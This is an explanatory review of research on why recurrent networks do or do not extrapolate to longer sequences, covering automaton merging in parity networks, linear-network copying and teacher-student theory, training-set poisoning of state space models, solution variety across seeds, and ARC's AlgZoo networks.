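According to the unexplored states hypothesis, a recurrent network fails on long sequences because training did not cover the hidden states it reaches there. To test this, Howe set the reflections by hand so that the network solved parity or $S_5$ exactly, set the additive term to zero, and then trained the network as usual.

The additive term grew throughout training. Accuracy at position 512 fell from 100 percent to 50 percent on parity and 23 percent on $S_5$. Networks that started from the same solution but had no additive term stayed at 100 percent. Setting the term back to zero after training restored full accuracy.

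Howe concludes that state coverage is not the deciding factor here. An exact solution to $S_5$ has few distinct hidden states, and short sequences can reach all of them. Training therefore began with good coverage and still moved the network away from the correct solution, which is strong evidence that good initial coverage is not enough.

Coverage may still contribute to the final failure. The hidden state grew with the additive term, and by position 512 the network may have been in states that no training sequence had reached. The coverage hypothesis could then describe how the trained network fails, while the growth of the additive term would explain how it reached those states. Training with state passing would help settle this. If the additive term then stopped growing, coverage would matter during training as well.

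Howe's single-author study covers one family of small networks with one optimiser. When the networks had more reflections than parity requires, removing the additive term repaired only one or two seeds in five. Howe notes that a different affine architecture, PD-SSM, has tracked $S_5$ accurately on long sequences with an additive term, so the term is not always harmful. In a language model, the term carries the content of the text and could not be deleted. All 202 runs took under an hour on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers can easily repeat them.

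Counting modulo 3 is the main exception. Even without the additive term, most of these networks failed, and with four reflections per symbol the median accuracy at position 512 was 0 percent. Accuracy below chance suggests that the state drifted consistently until it reached a wrong answer. The natural solution is to turn the state by 120 degrees for each step of the count. If each turn were 0.2 degrees too large, the error after 300 turns would be 60 degrees, which is halfway to the next state. But the $A_5$ task also relies on rotations, and its networks did not drift. Howe does not know why the two tasks differ.

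### Why counting is harder than tracking a group

Non-linear networks stayed accurate for 1,000 steps on finite groups but made errors when counting brackets for that long, because counting requires them to keep more states apart. With six cup orders, a network can give each order its own region of the hidden space and pull nearby states back towards the centre of that region. The weights don't need to be exact, because the next update corrects small errors.

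An unlimited count has no such fixed set of regions. The values in a tanh network lie between −1 and 1, so if one unit stores a thousand different counts, neighbouring counts are about 0.002 apart, which leaves little room to correct errors. The limit matters less on short strings. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), simple RNNs trained on brackets at length 16 stayed above 96 percent accuracy up to length 64, where the count cannot exceed 32.

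A ReLU or LSTM cell can hold larger numbers, but at high counts it behaves like an affine network. A single ReLU cell adds or subtracts while its count is positive, so it carries any error forward unchanged. In an LSTM, the gates receive the count only after it passes through tanh. For large counts, the result is always close to 1, so the gates receive nearly the same input for 100 as for 101. The update to the cell state is then almost affine, and the cell cannot correct a count of 100.3 to 100.

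Exact counting is still possible if the weights are exactly right, as they were in the LSTM that Lan, Chemla and Katzir built by hand. A larger network could also store the count as binary digits. Each digit has only two values, so the network could correct it in the same way as a parity state. A network with ten such digits could count reliably up to 1,023, and would then fail all at once instead of drifting. El-Naggar and colleagues tested only single-cell networks, which are too small to store a count this way, and left larger ones to later work.

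## When accuracy holds: how a rule replaces a table

A network trained on parity up to length 10 can stay correct for thousands of steps, even though failing at length 11 would not raise its training loss. If training still produces a rule, the reason must lie in how gradient descent moves among the solutions that fit the training data. Researchers have explained this for non-linear networks that learn an automaton and for linear networks that imitate another linear network. Both explanations depend on small initial weights.

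### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe tracked their parity network during training by extracting an automaton from its hidden states after every epoch, or full pass through the data. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs using plain gradient descent, with small initial weights and no penalty on large weights.

To extract the automaton, they ran the network on every training string and used the resulting hidden states as the automaton's states. Two strings shared a state if their hidden vectors differed by less than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the hidden states. Applying $f$ to a state and a symbol gave the transition, and applying $g$ gave the output. Unlike extraction by queries, this method does not search for new strings on which the network fails.

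When two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network produces the same outputs for any identical continuation, so merging two nodes of the tree also merges all the branches below them.

At the start of training, the automaton had only a few states with arbitrary outputs, because small weights made all the hidden vectors nearly equal. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. Just as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error then dropped at all tested lengths simultaneously, and the network remained accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

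If all the hidden states moved closer together, a fixed cutoff could make them appear to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out by measuring the average distance between hidden states, which rose throughout training.

### Why nearby states merge

Suppose the hidden states after 11 and 101 lie close together, and the network outputs 0 after 11 but 0.3 after 101. Both strings have even parity, so the target output for each is 0. Because $g$ is continuous, moving the second hidden state towards the first also moves its output towards 0, so a step that corrects the error brings the two states closer. The strings 11 and 1 have different targets, so moving their hidden states together would make at least one answer worse.

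A version with two numbers shows when the states meet completely. Let $D$ be the distance between two hidden states that should give the same output, and let $s$ be the slope of the output map between them, so that their outputs differ by $sD$. Gradient descent with very small steps reduces the squared difference by shrinking both numbers:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -a\,s^2 D, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -b\,s D^2$$

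Here $a$ and $b$ are the learning rates of the hidden states and the output map. Under these equations, $bD^2 - as^2$ stays constant. Training ends when $sD = 0$, so either $s$ or $D$ has to reach zero.

With $a = b = 1$, a pair that starts at $D = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$ ends at $D = 0$ and $s = 0.49$, so the states have merged. A pair that starts at $D = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$ ends at $D = 0.49$ and $s = 0$. In this second case, the network gives both states the same output but keeps them separate, as in a table. Both results fit the data equally well.

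### The merger condition

The full model of van Rossem and Saxe covers two histories, meaning two strings the network has already read, and the $N$ continuations that follow them in the training data. It predicts the final distance between their hidden states:

$$D_\infty^2 = \frac{P}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{P^2}{4} + Q}, \qquad P = D_0^2 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}S_0, \qquad Q = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}T$$

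- $D_0$ is the distance between the two hidden states at the start of training.
- $S_0$ is the initial squared slope of the output maps, averaged over the continuations.
- $T$ is the average squared difference between the two histories' targets after the same continuation.
- $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the hidden states and the output maps.

The states merge when $Q = 0$ and $P < 0$. $Q = 0$ means that the two histories have the same target after every continuation in the data. $P < 0$ is the condition from the two-number version, with $N$ added. More continuations favour merging because they all act on the same two hidden states, whereas each output map learns from only one continuation.

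Van Rossem and Saxe then estimate how $D_0$ and $S_0$ depend on string length. Let $G$, which is below 1, measure how much one update shrinks distances between hidden states at the start of training. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter history and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation. Then $D_0^2$ is roughly proportional to $G^m$ and $S_0$ to $G^n$, and the condition becomes

$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

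where $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ are the targets of the two histories after continuation $i$, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

In the parity data, $n$ is 0 because every history has its own target. The right-hand side is then $N/G^m$, which rises with longer histories, more data and smaller weights. If $G$ is 0.1, adding one symbol to both histories multiplies $1/G^m$ by ten and roughly halves $N$, because fewer continuations fit within ten symbols. The right-hand side therefore increases about fivefold. Because $C$ is unknown, the condition predicts which changes will help but not where the threshold lies.

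### How well the predictions hold

All 103,460 pairs of strings whose hidden states merged agreed on every future output. For parity, this is weaker support than it appears, because two strings with different parities have different immediate targets, so a network that fits the training data cannot give them nearly identical hidden states. Almost any network with zero training error would pass this check.

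The predictions about length, data and weights are more demanding. Agreeing pairs began to merge only when the shorter string exceeded a certain length, as the condition requires. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50 to 100 percent across a sharp boundary. Networks with enough data and small enough initial weights learned a finite automaton, while the rest kept their trees.

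Some agreeing pairs did not merge, even above the length threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some pairs never come close enough for the mechanism to act. This explains why the final automaton has redundant states. Gradient descent only has to merge enough states to close every branch, and nothing drives it toward the smallest automaton.

The model also gives a possible reason why the tree appears first, even though merging from the start would be quicker. The network computes the hidden state after $k$ symbols by applying $f$ $k$ times, so a change in the weights affects that state about $k$ times. The hidden states of two agreeing histories of different lengths therefore move at different speeds during training, and they can move apart before they merge. In the experiments, pairs with a larger difference in length did separate more often before merging. The whole later fall in the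 number of states came from agreeing pairs that had first moved apart.

Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with a tanh network, with randomly generated automata of one to seven states, and with a network whose output map had a jump. The last result was noisier, but it suggests that the output map need not be strictly continuous if moving two states together brings their outputs closer on average. In a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states showed no clear merging.

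### When short strings are enough

According to van Rossem and Saxe, a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, which is 2 for parity. This condition is too weak as stated, because the tree whose bottom branches return to the root meets it and still fails at length 11.

The guarantee depends on which states have merged. Suppose every string of length 10 has the same hidden state and parity as some shorter string. On a longer input, we can then replace the first ten symbols with that shorter string, continue reading, and replace again whenever the string reaches ten symbols. No replacement changes the hidden state or the parity, so the network's answer on an input of any length is the same as its answer on some string of at most ten symbols, which training has made correct. In the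 tree that returns to the root, no string of length 10 has a matching shorter string, so this argument does not apply.

Parity is an easy case because the current answer reveals the state. This isn't true when the task is to decide whether the number of ones is divisible by 3, because remainders of 1 and 2 both require the answer "no". If training stops at length 10, two strings of that length with these remainders have the same target and no continuations in the data, so the merger condition allows them to merge. If they merge and the next symbol is a 1, the network must get one of them wrong.

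Training strings therefore have to continue past the point where each transition first occurs. Chen and colleagues derived a length of $2c - 2$ for a task with $c$ states. Reaching every state takes up to $c - 1$ symbols, trying each transition takes one more, and telling the resulting states apart takes up to $c - 2$ more. For divisibility by 3, with three states, the total is 4.

This length is sufficient for a learner that always chooses the smallest automaton that fits. If the learned automaton has $r$ states, the same kind of argument requires all strings up to length $c + r - 2$. Perfect accuracy on parity up to length 10 would prove an automaton correct only if it had at most ten states. Van Rossem and Saxe did not need such a bound, because they could reduce the extracted automaton and compare it directly with the two-state machine.

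More complex languages may have no usable bound. Chen and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as palindromes, no computable function of the grammar's size gives a sufficient training length.

### From nearly equal states to exact ones

The merging theory leaves out much of what happens in a real network. It treats the hidden states and the output maps as free to move independently, although they share the same weights. It covers only pairs of nearby states and assumes that every continuation that follows one history in the data also follows the other. It omits noise, regularisation and influences from more distant states. Van Rossem and Saxe checked one simplification, the linear approximation of the output maps. For pairs that merged, the linear term was at least ten times as large as the next term.

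Extraction adds a further approximation by treating almost identical vectors as the same state. Small differences between these vectors could grow over many steps, as errors do in some affine networks. The tests at length 10,000 make this unlikely for parity, but they do not prove that the automaton describes the network at every length. Howe also found correct automata hidden by an additive term, so poor accuracy does not prove that no automaton is present.

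*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) gives such a proof for binary addition. A tanh network reads two numbers bit by bit, lowest first, and must remember whether to carry a 1. For 3 + 1, it reads (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0) and outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 100 in binary, or 4. Anselmi trained networks with as few as two hidden units on 256, 64 or 16 additions. The smallest set contains every sum of two numbers from 0 to 3, which is enough to cover all four input pairs both with and without a carry.

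In the exact solutions, the hidden states occupy separate regions, and each update sends every point of a region into the interior of the correct next region. A small error therefore cannot move the state into the wrong region at any later step. Small enough changes to the weights also leave the regions in place, so these networks do not need exact weights, unlike the single-cell bracket counters.

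Anselmi's proofs cover weights derived by hand from trained networks and weights built directly for three and four hidden units. Training used a custom loss, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training finds exact solutions. Anselmi argues that a suitably optimised network inevitably converges to such a solution. This is more plausible because a whole region of weights is exact, but training may still not reach that region.

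### A copying network with a delayed echo

Linear networks allow a more complete analysis because a formula gives their output at every length. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues study the update

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

in which each input $x_t$ is a single number, $A$ is a square matrix, and $B$ and $C$ are the input and output weights. An input contributes $CB$ times its value to the output at once, $CAB$ times its value one step later, and $CA^jB$ times its value after $j$ steps.

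The task is to copy the latest input, so $CB$ should be 1 and $CA^jB$ should be 0 for every $j \geq 1$. On independent random inputs of length $k$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 (CB - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (CA^jB)^2$$

It contains nothing about delays of $k$ or more steps, however many training sequences there are.

A ring of hidden units, in which every value moves one place at each step, exploits this gap. The table shows a ring of four units, with a training length of 3, reading the inputs 5, 2, 7, 1, 3 and 0. Each new input enters at unit 1, which also gives the output.

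| Step | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The first input reappears at step 5. Adding 100 times the value of unit 4 to the output makes the error appear earlier, at step 4, the first step beyond the training length. The output there is 501 instead of 1, but the first three outputs are still correct.

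Such an echo is impossible when the training sequences have more steps than the network has units. In a linear network with $d$ units, each response $CA^jB$ with $j > d$ is a fixed weighted sum of the $d$ responses before it, so if the loss forces $d$ consecutive responses to be zero, all later ones are zero too. The four-unit network would need training sequences of length 5.

### Why gradient descent avoids the echo

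For wider networks, extrapolation depends on how training starts. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues assume that $A$ starts symmetric and that $B$ and $C$ start with the same numbers ($C = B^\top$). Because $B$ and $C$ play the same role in the loss, gradient descent preserves both properties at every step. Values in the ring travel in only one direction, so the ring is not symmetric and training from this start cannot reach it.

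With these symmetries, the response after two steps is a squared length:

$$CA^2B = B^\top A^\top A B = \|AB\|^2$$

Training sequences of length 3 include this delay, so a loss of zero requires $AB = 0$, which makes $CA^jB = 0$ for every $j \geq 1$. Training on sequences of length 3 is therefore enough for a network of any width. The matrix $A$ does not have to be zero, and in the experiments it usually was not, but it acted only on directions that the inputs did not affect.

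The proof holds only if the loss is exactly zero, which real training does not reach. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues give a symmetric four-unit network whose echo of the input doubles at every step. If the echo starts at 0.0001, the training loss at length 3 is about one ten-millionth, but after 14 steps the echo is 1.6 times the original input.

Their experiments used ordinary random starting weights, without the symmetries, and the Adam optimiser. Linear networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 30 units learned the copying task from sequences of length 5 and remained accurate up to length 15. When the researchers deliberately added wrong targets for later steps, the same architectures still fitted the first five steps but failed afterwards. Training can therefore find solutions that fit and then fail, but ordinary training did not end in them. The linear network's weights also moved towards the symmetric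 form during training. The same pattern held when the correct outputs came from a linear network with a three-number memory. However, a test at three times the training length would miss a slow drift.

### Tasks that require memory

Copying needs no memory, so these results could reflect a general tendency to forget. In *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a network (the student) on the outputs of a small linear network (the teacher). They found that the student tends towards a state with few dimensions. Such a state can still carry information from early inputs. A running total, for example, needs only one number but depends on every input since the start.

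A student of any width provably extrapolates if it has the same symmetries, reaches zero loss, and trains on sequences whose length is more than twice the dimension of the teacher's state.

The case of a one-number teacher shows why. Suppose the teacher's responses are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, each 0.9 times the last. In a symmetric student, the response after $j$ steps is

$$CA^jB = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i^j$$

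where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches its independent directions. The weights $p_i$ are squares, so they cannot be negative, and they sum to 1 because the first response is 1. They therefore form a probability distribution over the eigenvalues. Matching the next two responses gives it a mean of 0.9 and a mean square of 0.81, so its variance is $0.81 - 0.9^2 = 0$. All the weight must lie on 0.9, and every later response is correct.

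With training sequences of length 2, the loss would determine only the mean. A student that gives half its weight to 0.8 and half to 1.0 would fit the training data, but its response after 20 steps would be 0.51 instead of the teacher's 0.12. A teacher with more dimensions has a distribution over more values, so it takes more responses to determine that distribution, which explains the factor of two.

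In the experiments, a student with 40 units, learning from a teacher with a five-dimensional state, extrapolated when the training length exceeded about 10. For a student with 50 units and a ten-dimensional teacher, the threshold was again about twice the teacher's dimension, even without the symmetries. A GRU with 100 units, learning from a GRU with 10, needed sequences of about 40, four times the teacher's size. Students trained at length 30 followed the teacher for 30 steps and then diverged, while those trained at length 60 kept following it. No one has explained why the GRU needs sequences twice as long relative to the teacher's size.

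The theory also justifies part of its starting assumption. When all the weights are very small, $B$ grows at a rate proportional to $C^\top$, and $C^\top$ grows at a rate proportional to $B$. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks at the same rate, so $B$ and $C^\top$ become nearly equal early in training, as the theory assumes. The symmetry of $A$ remains an assumption.

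A further theorem covers students whose loss is small but not zero, if their weights stay bounded and the teacher is stable. The loss it requires is too small to be practical. To guarantee that a student matches each of the first 100 responses of a one-number teacher to within 0.1, the loss would have to be around $10^{-396}$, ignoring constants. The observed extrapolation is much better than the theorem guarantees.

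### A correct training example that does harm

These theorems assume unlimited random training data. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding one correctly labelled sequence to a finite training set can make a linear network lose its ability to extrapolate.

The simplest student has fixed input and output weights, and training adjusts only its multipliers $a_1, \ldots, a_d$. Its response after $j$ steps is the sum of the $a_i^j$. The teacher's response is 1 at every delay of one step or more, so the student should set one multiplier to 1 and the rest to 0.

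In an example with eight multipliers and training sequences of length 7, the sequence 1000000 tests only the response after six steps and requires $\sum_i a_i^6 = 1$. The gradient on each multiplier is proportional to $a_i^5$. If one multiplier starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first has a gradient 32 times as large. It grows to 1 while the others stay near zero, which is the right solution.

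Adding the sequence 0000010, which tests the response after one step, also requires $\sum_i a_i = 1$. The right solution satisfies this too, but the new example pushes every multiplier equally, so the largest loses much of its advantage. Some wrong solutions also fit both sequences. With two multipliers near 0.89 and six near −0.13, for example, the response after 20 steps is about 0.2 instead of 1.

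Slutzky and colleagues prove that, from some sets of starting weights, gradient descent on the first sequence alone finds a solution that extrapolates, while gradient descent on both finds one that fits them but does not extrapolate. The proof guarantees an error of only about 0.001 for a network of this size, but the measured effects were larger. On a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the added sequences raised the average error from 0.0013 to 0.05 in the setting of the theorem. With more training sequences and trainable input and output weights, the average error rose from 0.19 to 16.6.

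A learner that always chose the simplest solution that fits would not behave like this. Another correct example can only rule out wrong candidates, so if the true rule was already the simplest one that fit, it would still be. Gradient descent's tendency towards small automata or low-dimensional states therefore depends on the training examples as well as the task.

The harmful sequences have relatively large values near the end. The experiments used small networks with near-zero starting weights, and Slutzky and colleagues note that the starting weights covered by their proof may be rare. Even so, an experimenter who changes only the random seed could miss a failure caused by the choice of training sequences. Drawing a new training set for some of the runs would help reveal it.

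## Networks that fit equally well but extrapolate differently

Networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different solutions from different random starting weights when several solutions fit the data equally well. Researchers call this underspecification. In the three-cup experiments, for example, one affine architecture extrapolated much further with one random seed than with the others. A result from a single seed therefore doesn't establish how well the architecture extrapolates in general.

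### Two neurons with three kinds of solution

In an early study of this variety, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 networks with only two neurons each. The state $x$ is a pair of numbers that changes continuously:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W\tanh(x)$$

The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Training adjusts only the four numbers in $W$, and the loss does not depend on anything after time 10.

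Turner and colleagues describe three kinds of solution. In the first, the network's state settles near the target at a stable fixed point, a state that doesn't change over time and attracts nearby states. In the second, it enters a limit cycle, a closed loop that passes near the target and repeats indefinitely. In the third, it passes through the target and then decays towards zero. All three fit the training data, but only the first keeps the state near the target afterwards.

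A linear version of the task shows why training can't always move smoothly from one solution to another. The network multiplies its state by a matrix at each step and has to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. A matrix that turns the state by 45 degrees does this, and so does one that turns it by 225 degrees, because two such turns make 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90. After a third step, the two networks are in opposite states. Solutions to this version lie on several separate branches, and the starting weights affect which branch training reaches.

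### Reproducing a time interval

Turner and colleagues also trained 400 tanh networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one, interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and then a Set pulse, and must produce a Go pulse after the same interval. If Set comes 30 steps after Ready, for example, Go should come 30 steps after Set. The training intervals ranged from 20 to 50 steps.

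One network used the same path through its hidden states for the wait between Ready and Set and the wait between Set and Go. The Ready pulse started the state along a path that ended in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse moved it to a different point on that path. If the whole path takes 60 steps, for example, a Set pulse after 45 steps moves the state to the point 45 steps from the end, so Go comes at the right time. But if Set is due after 80 steps, the state reaches the end first and the network produces Go before it has received Set. Turner and colleagues saw this premature Go pulse when they tested the network on longer intervals.

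Another network used separate regions of its hidden space for the two waits. After Ready, its state followed a nearly circular path, which longer intervals revealed to be a limit cycle. If one cycle took 120 steps, then after 150 steps the state would be back where it was after 30, and a Set pulse at that point would make the network wait 30 steps instead of 150. A network whose state came to rest while waiting for Set would instead produce the same delay for every long interval.

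To group the networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph:

1. Run the network without input until its state repeats a cycle or almost stops moving.
2. Go back to points along the way where the task allows a pulse, give the network that pulse, and run it again.
3. Merge paths that converge, judging the distance between them relative to the speed of the state.
4. Combine states that have the same output and the same possible pasts and futures.

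The resulting graph shows, for example, whether Go can occur before Set. It omits the timing, so it cannot show whether the network reproduces an interval accurately. It also covers only the inputs chosen for step 2.

Four graphs accounted for 93 percent of the 400 networks. Turner and colleagues then tried to predict each network's graph from its activity on the training intervals. Their predictions were better than chance but often mixed up two of the four types, which behaved similarly until after the Go pulse. Hidden states recorded during ordinary trials therefore only partly predicted what a network would do outside those trials.

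### How tasks and architectures affect the variety

The delayed discrimination task produced more types, and the eight most common graphs covered only 69 percent of the networks. In this task, the network receives two pulses of different strengths, separated by a delay, and must indicate which was stronger. Some networks stored the first pulse with approximate fixed points, one for each strength. Others used limit cycles and still answered correctly at the trained delays. In one of these, the output oscillated when the researchers used stronger pulses and longer delays.

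Changing the architecture changed how often each type occurred. On interval reproduction, the most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 tanh networks, but some types occurred in tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs. A difference between one GRU and one tanh network could therefore come from their architectures or from the particular solutions those two networks happened to learn.

The networks differed much less on a fourth task, in which they received two streams of numbers and had to add up the one selected by a context signal. All of them learned a similar solution, although the size of their errors on unusual inputs varied. Turner and colleagues suggest that this task constrains the networks more because they have to give an informative output at every step, whereas the other three tasks require one only at the end. Parity networks that report the running answer after every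 symbol are constrained in the same way, so training on final answers alone should produce more variety. The studies described here did not test this conjecture directly.

### Measuring the spread between seeds

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how four factors change the variety of solutions. They trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped each run at about the same training loss. They then doubled the trial length for three of the tasks and the delay for the fourth, delayed discrimination. They measured variety in behaviour as the standard deviation of the test loss across seeds. They also compared how the networks' hidden states changed over time and how far apart their weights were.

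| Factor increased | Variety in behaviour at double length | Variety in hidden-state dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Feature learning | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Network width | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

A task was more complex when, for example, the network had to remember more separate bits at once. Feature learning is the extent to which training changes the random internal representations a network starts with. Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant when they varied network width, because wider networks otherwise tend to do less feature learning, which can increase the variety in their dynamics.

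A low standard deviation does not mean that the networks extrapolate well. It would be zero if all 50 networks failed equally badly at double length. Networks that fail in different ways can also have the same loss, so the standard deviation could miss groups that Turner's graphs would separate.

Networks with more feature learning had more similar dynamics on the training task, but they differed more from each other on longer trials and had higher average loss there. Similar hidden states at the trained lengths are therefore weak evidence that networks will extrapolate alike.

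This result also seems to conflict with van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiments, where small initial weights, which usually increase feature learning, helped networks extrapolate. Parity has two discrete states and an exact rule, while several of these tasks involve continuous quantities that can drift. This might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tests it.

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to produce rhythms also developed different internal structures, even though they had the same task and loss. One feature, the relative independence of the neurons that generate the slow theta rhythm, largely persisted across training runs. Repeated runs can thus separate features that the task tends to produce from those that arise by chance in one run.

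### Penalising similarity to an earlier network

Training more seeds will not reveal a solution that ordinary training almost never reaches. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore trained new networks to differ from earlier ones:

1. Train a reference network on the task in the usual way.
2. Start a second network on the same task. For each batch of inputs, record the activity of both networks.
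3. Remove the part of each network's activity that determines its output, since two networks that solve the task must agree on that part.
4. Find the linear formula that best predicts the reference network's remaining activity from the new network's. Calculate the share of the reference activity that it explains.
5. Add this share, multiplied by 0.05, to the new network's loss, and update the new network's weights.
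6. To find another solution, train a third network with a penalty for similarity to each of the first two.

Step 4 predicts the reference network's activity from the new network's, and this direction matters. Suppose the new network copied the reference solution in a few dimensions of its activity and had large, irrelevant fluctuations in the rest. Predicting in the opposite direction would account for very little of the new network's activity, so a penalty based on that prediction would be close to zero. The penalty in step 4 would stay at its maximum, because the new network's activity would still predict the reference activity perfectly.

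Qian and Pehlevan compared the alternatives with 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks. The ordinary networks all used the same basic solution for each task, despite different seeds and initial weight scales. To remember three bits, for example, they used eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits. The first alternative network's state oscillated, with no stable fixed points for these combinations, but its output still followed the correct bits with slight imperfections.

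The alternative networks also stored continuous values in states that changed over time. In a task that requires remembering an angle, the ordinary networks stored each angle at a different point on a ring of nearly fixed states. In the first alternative network, the states rotated during the delay but kept their relative order. The direction in hidden space that encoded the angle rotated with them, so a decoder that used one fixed direction would lose the angle even though the network still stored it.

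### When the alternatives did better

The ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions. Outside them, most of the alternatives' gains came with high noise:

| Task | Changes in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the selected stream | Input noise, trial length | The second alternative did moderately better with high noise and remained robust on longer trials |
| Remembering three bits | Input noise, trial length | Most networks scored almost the same, but the second alternative did moderately better with high noise |
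| Remembering an angle | Input noise, share of the trial spent remembering | The first alternative did better when both were high and worse when the memory period was short |

In the angle test, Qian and Pehlevan kept the combined duration of the stimulus and memory periods fixed, so the test did not measure extrapolation to longer sequences. A longer memory period also meant that the noisy angle was shown for less time. The first alternative's advantage could therefore come from better use of a brief stimulus as well as better memory. The second alternative never outperformed the ordinary networks on this task, probably because it had not learned the task as well.

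These comparisons also have the seed problem described above. They compare one network from each round of the procedure with 40 ordinary networks, so they show that a different solution can do better, but not that the similarity penalty usually produces a better one.

Penalties on weights or activity can also change the solution a network learns. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks that had to reproduce a number after a fixed delay. Penalising large weights favoured a value that persisted through the delay, while penalising activity favoured a brief surge in the output at the required time. In tanh networks, a strong enough activity penalty eliminated the stable fixed points.

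The brief surge makes a network more sensitive to noise. If the state is small during the delay, the network must amplify it strongly to produce the right output, and this amplifies noise too. For linear networks, Qian and Pehlevan prove that the total activity multiplied by the sensitivity to noise is at least the square of the delay. On a more realistic task based on recordings from mice, only networks trained with noise held a memory through an extended delay. Any report of how an architecture extrapolates should therefore state the regularisation and training noise used.

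### AlgZoo: a small network that is hard to explain

Even a very small network can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that develops methods for explaining neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers. It includes ReLU networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position.

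These networks have one output for each position in the list, so they work only at a fixed length. ARC measured their accuracy on random lists of that length and did not test longer ones.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Above 99.99% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
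| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a hand-built version that is always right. For inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, its final hidden state is

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)\big)$$

The score for the first position is the first entry minus the second, which equals $x_1 - x_0$. The score for the second position is the negative of this, $x_0 - x_1$. If $x_1$ is larger, the first position has the higher score, which is correct because $x_0$ is then the second-largest number. This argument covers every pair of unequal inputs, not just those that a tester tries.

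ARC judges an explanation by whether it lets us estimate a network's accuracy from the weights. In a full explanation, the estimate must not rely on more unexplained coincidences than training had to select for. An explanation that checks each region of the input space separately would resemble a lookup table. This can work for two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list.

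In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden units. One holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest input, or zero if all earlier inputs were negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest input raises that maximum. Others help calculate the maximum with one number left out, which gives the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. A hand-built network based on this idea reached 99 percent accuracy, but it needed 22 hidden units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to it.

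A test on 10,000 random lists would measure this network's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy from the weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Public replies to the release described further structure, including a spiral path in the hidden state that encodes position, but did not provide such an estimate. One reader found that accuracy rose to 100 percent when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero. This suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors, but it does not explain how.

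ARC also released five more networks with the same architecture but different seeds, and expects a good method to work on them too. An explanation that depends on the role of one particular unit may not apply to these other networks.

### A procedure for comparing solutions

A tester can combine these methods to find out which solutions an architecture learns and how often.

1. Train about 50 networks with different seeds to the same training loss, since ten would usually miss a solution that occurs in only 5 percent of runs.
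2. Test every network on the same inputs outside the trained range. Vary length and content separately, and save the outputs as well as the scores.
3. Group the networks by how they fail. On interval reproduction, for example, separate those that produce Go too early from those whose delays repeat. Report the size of each group.
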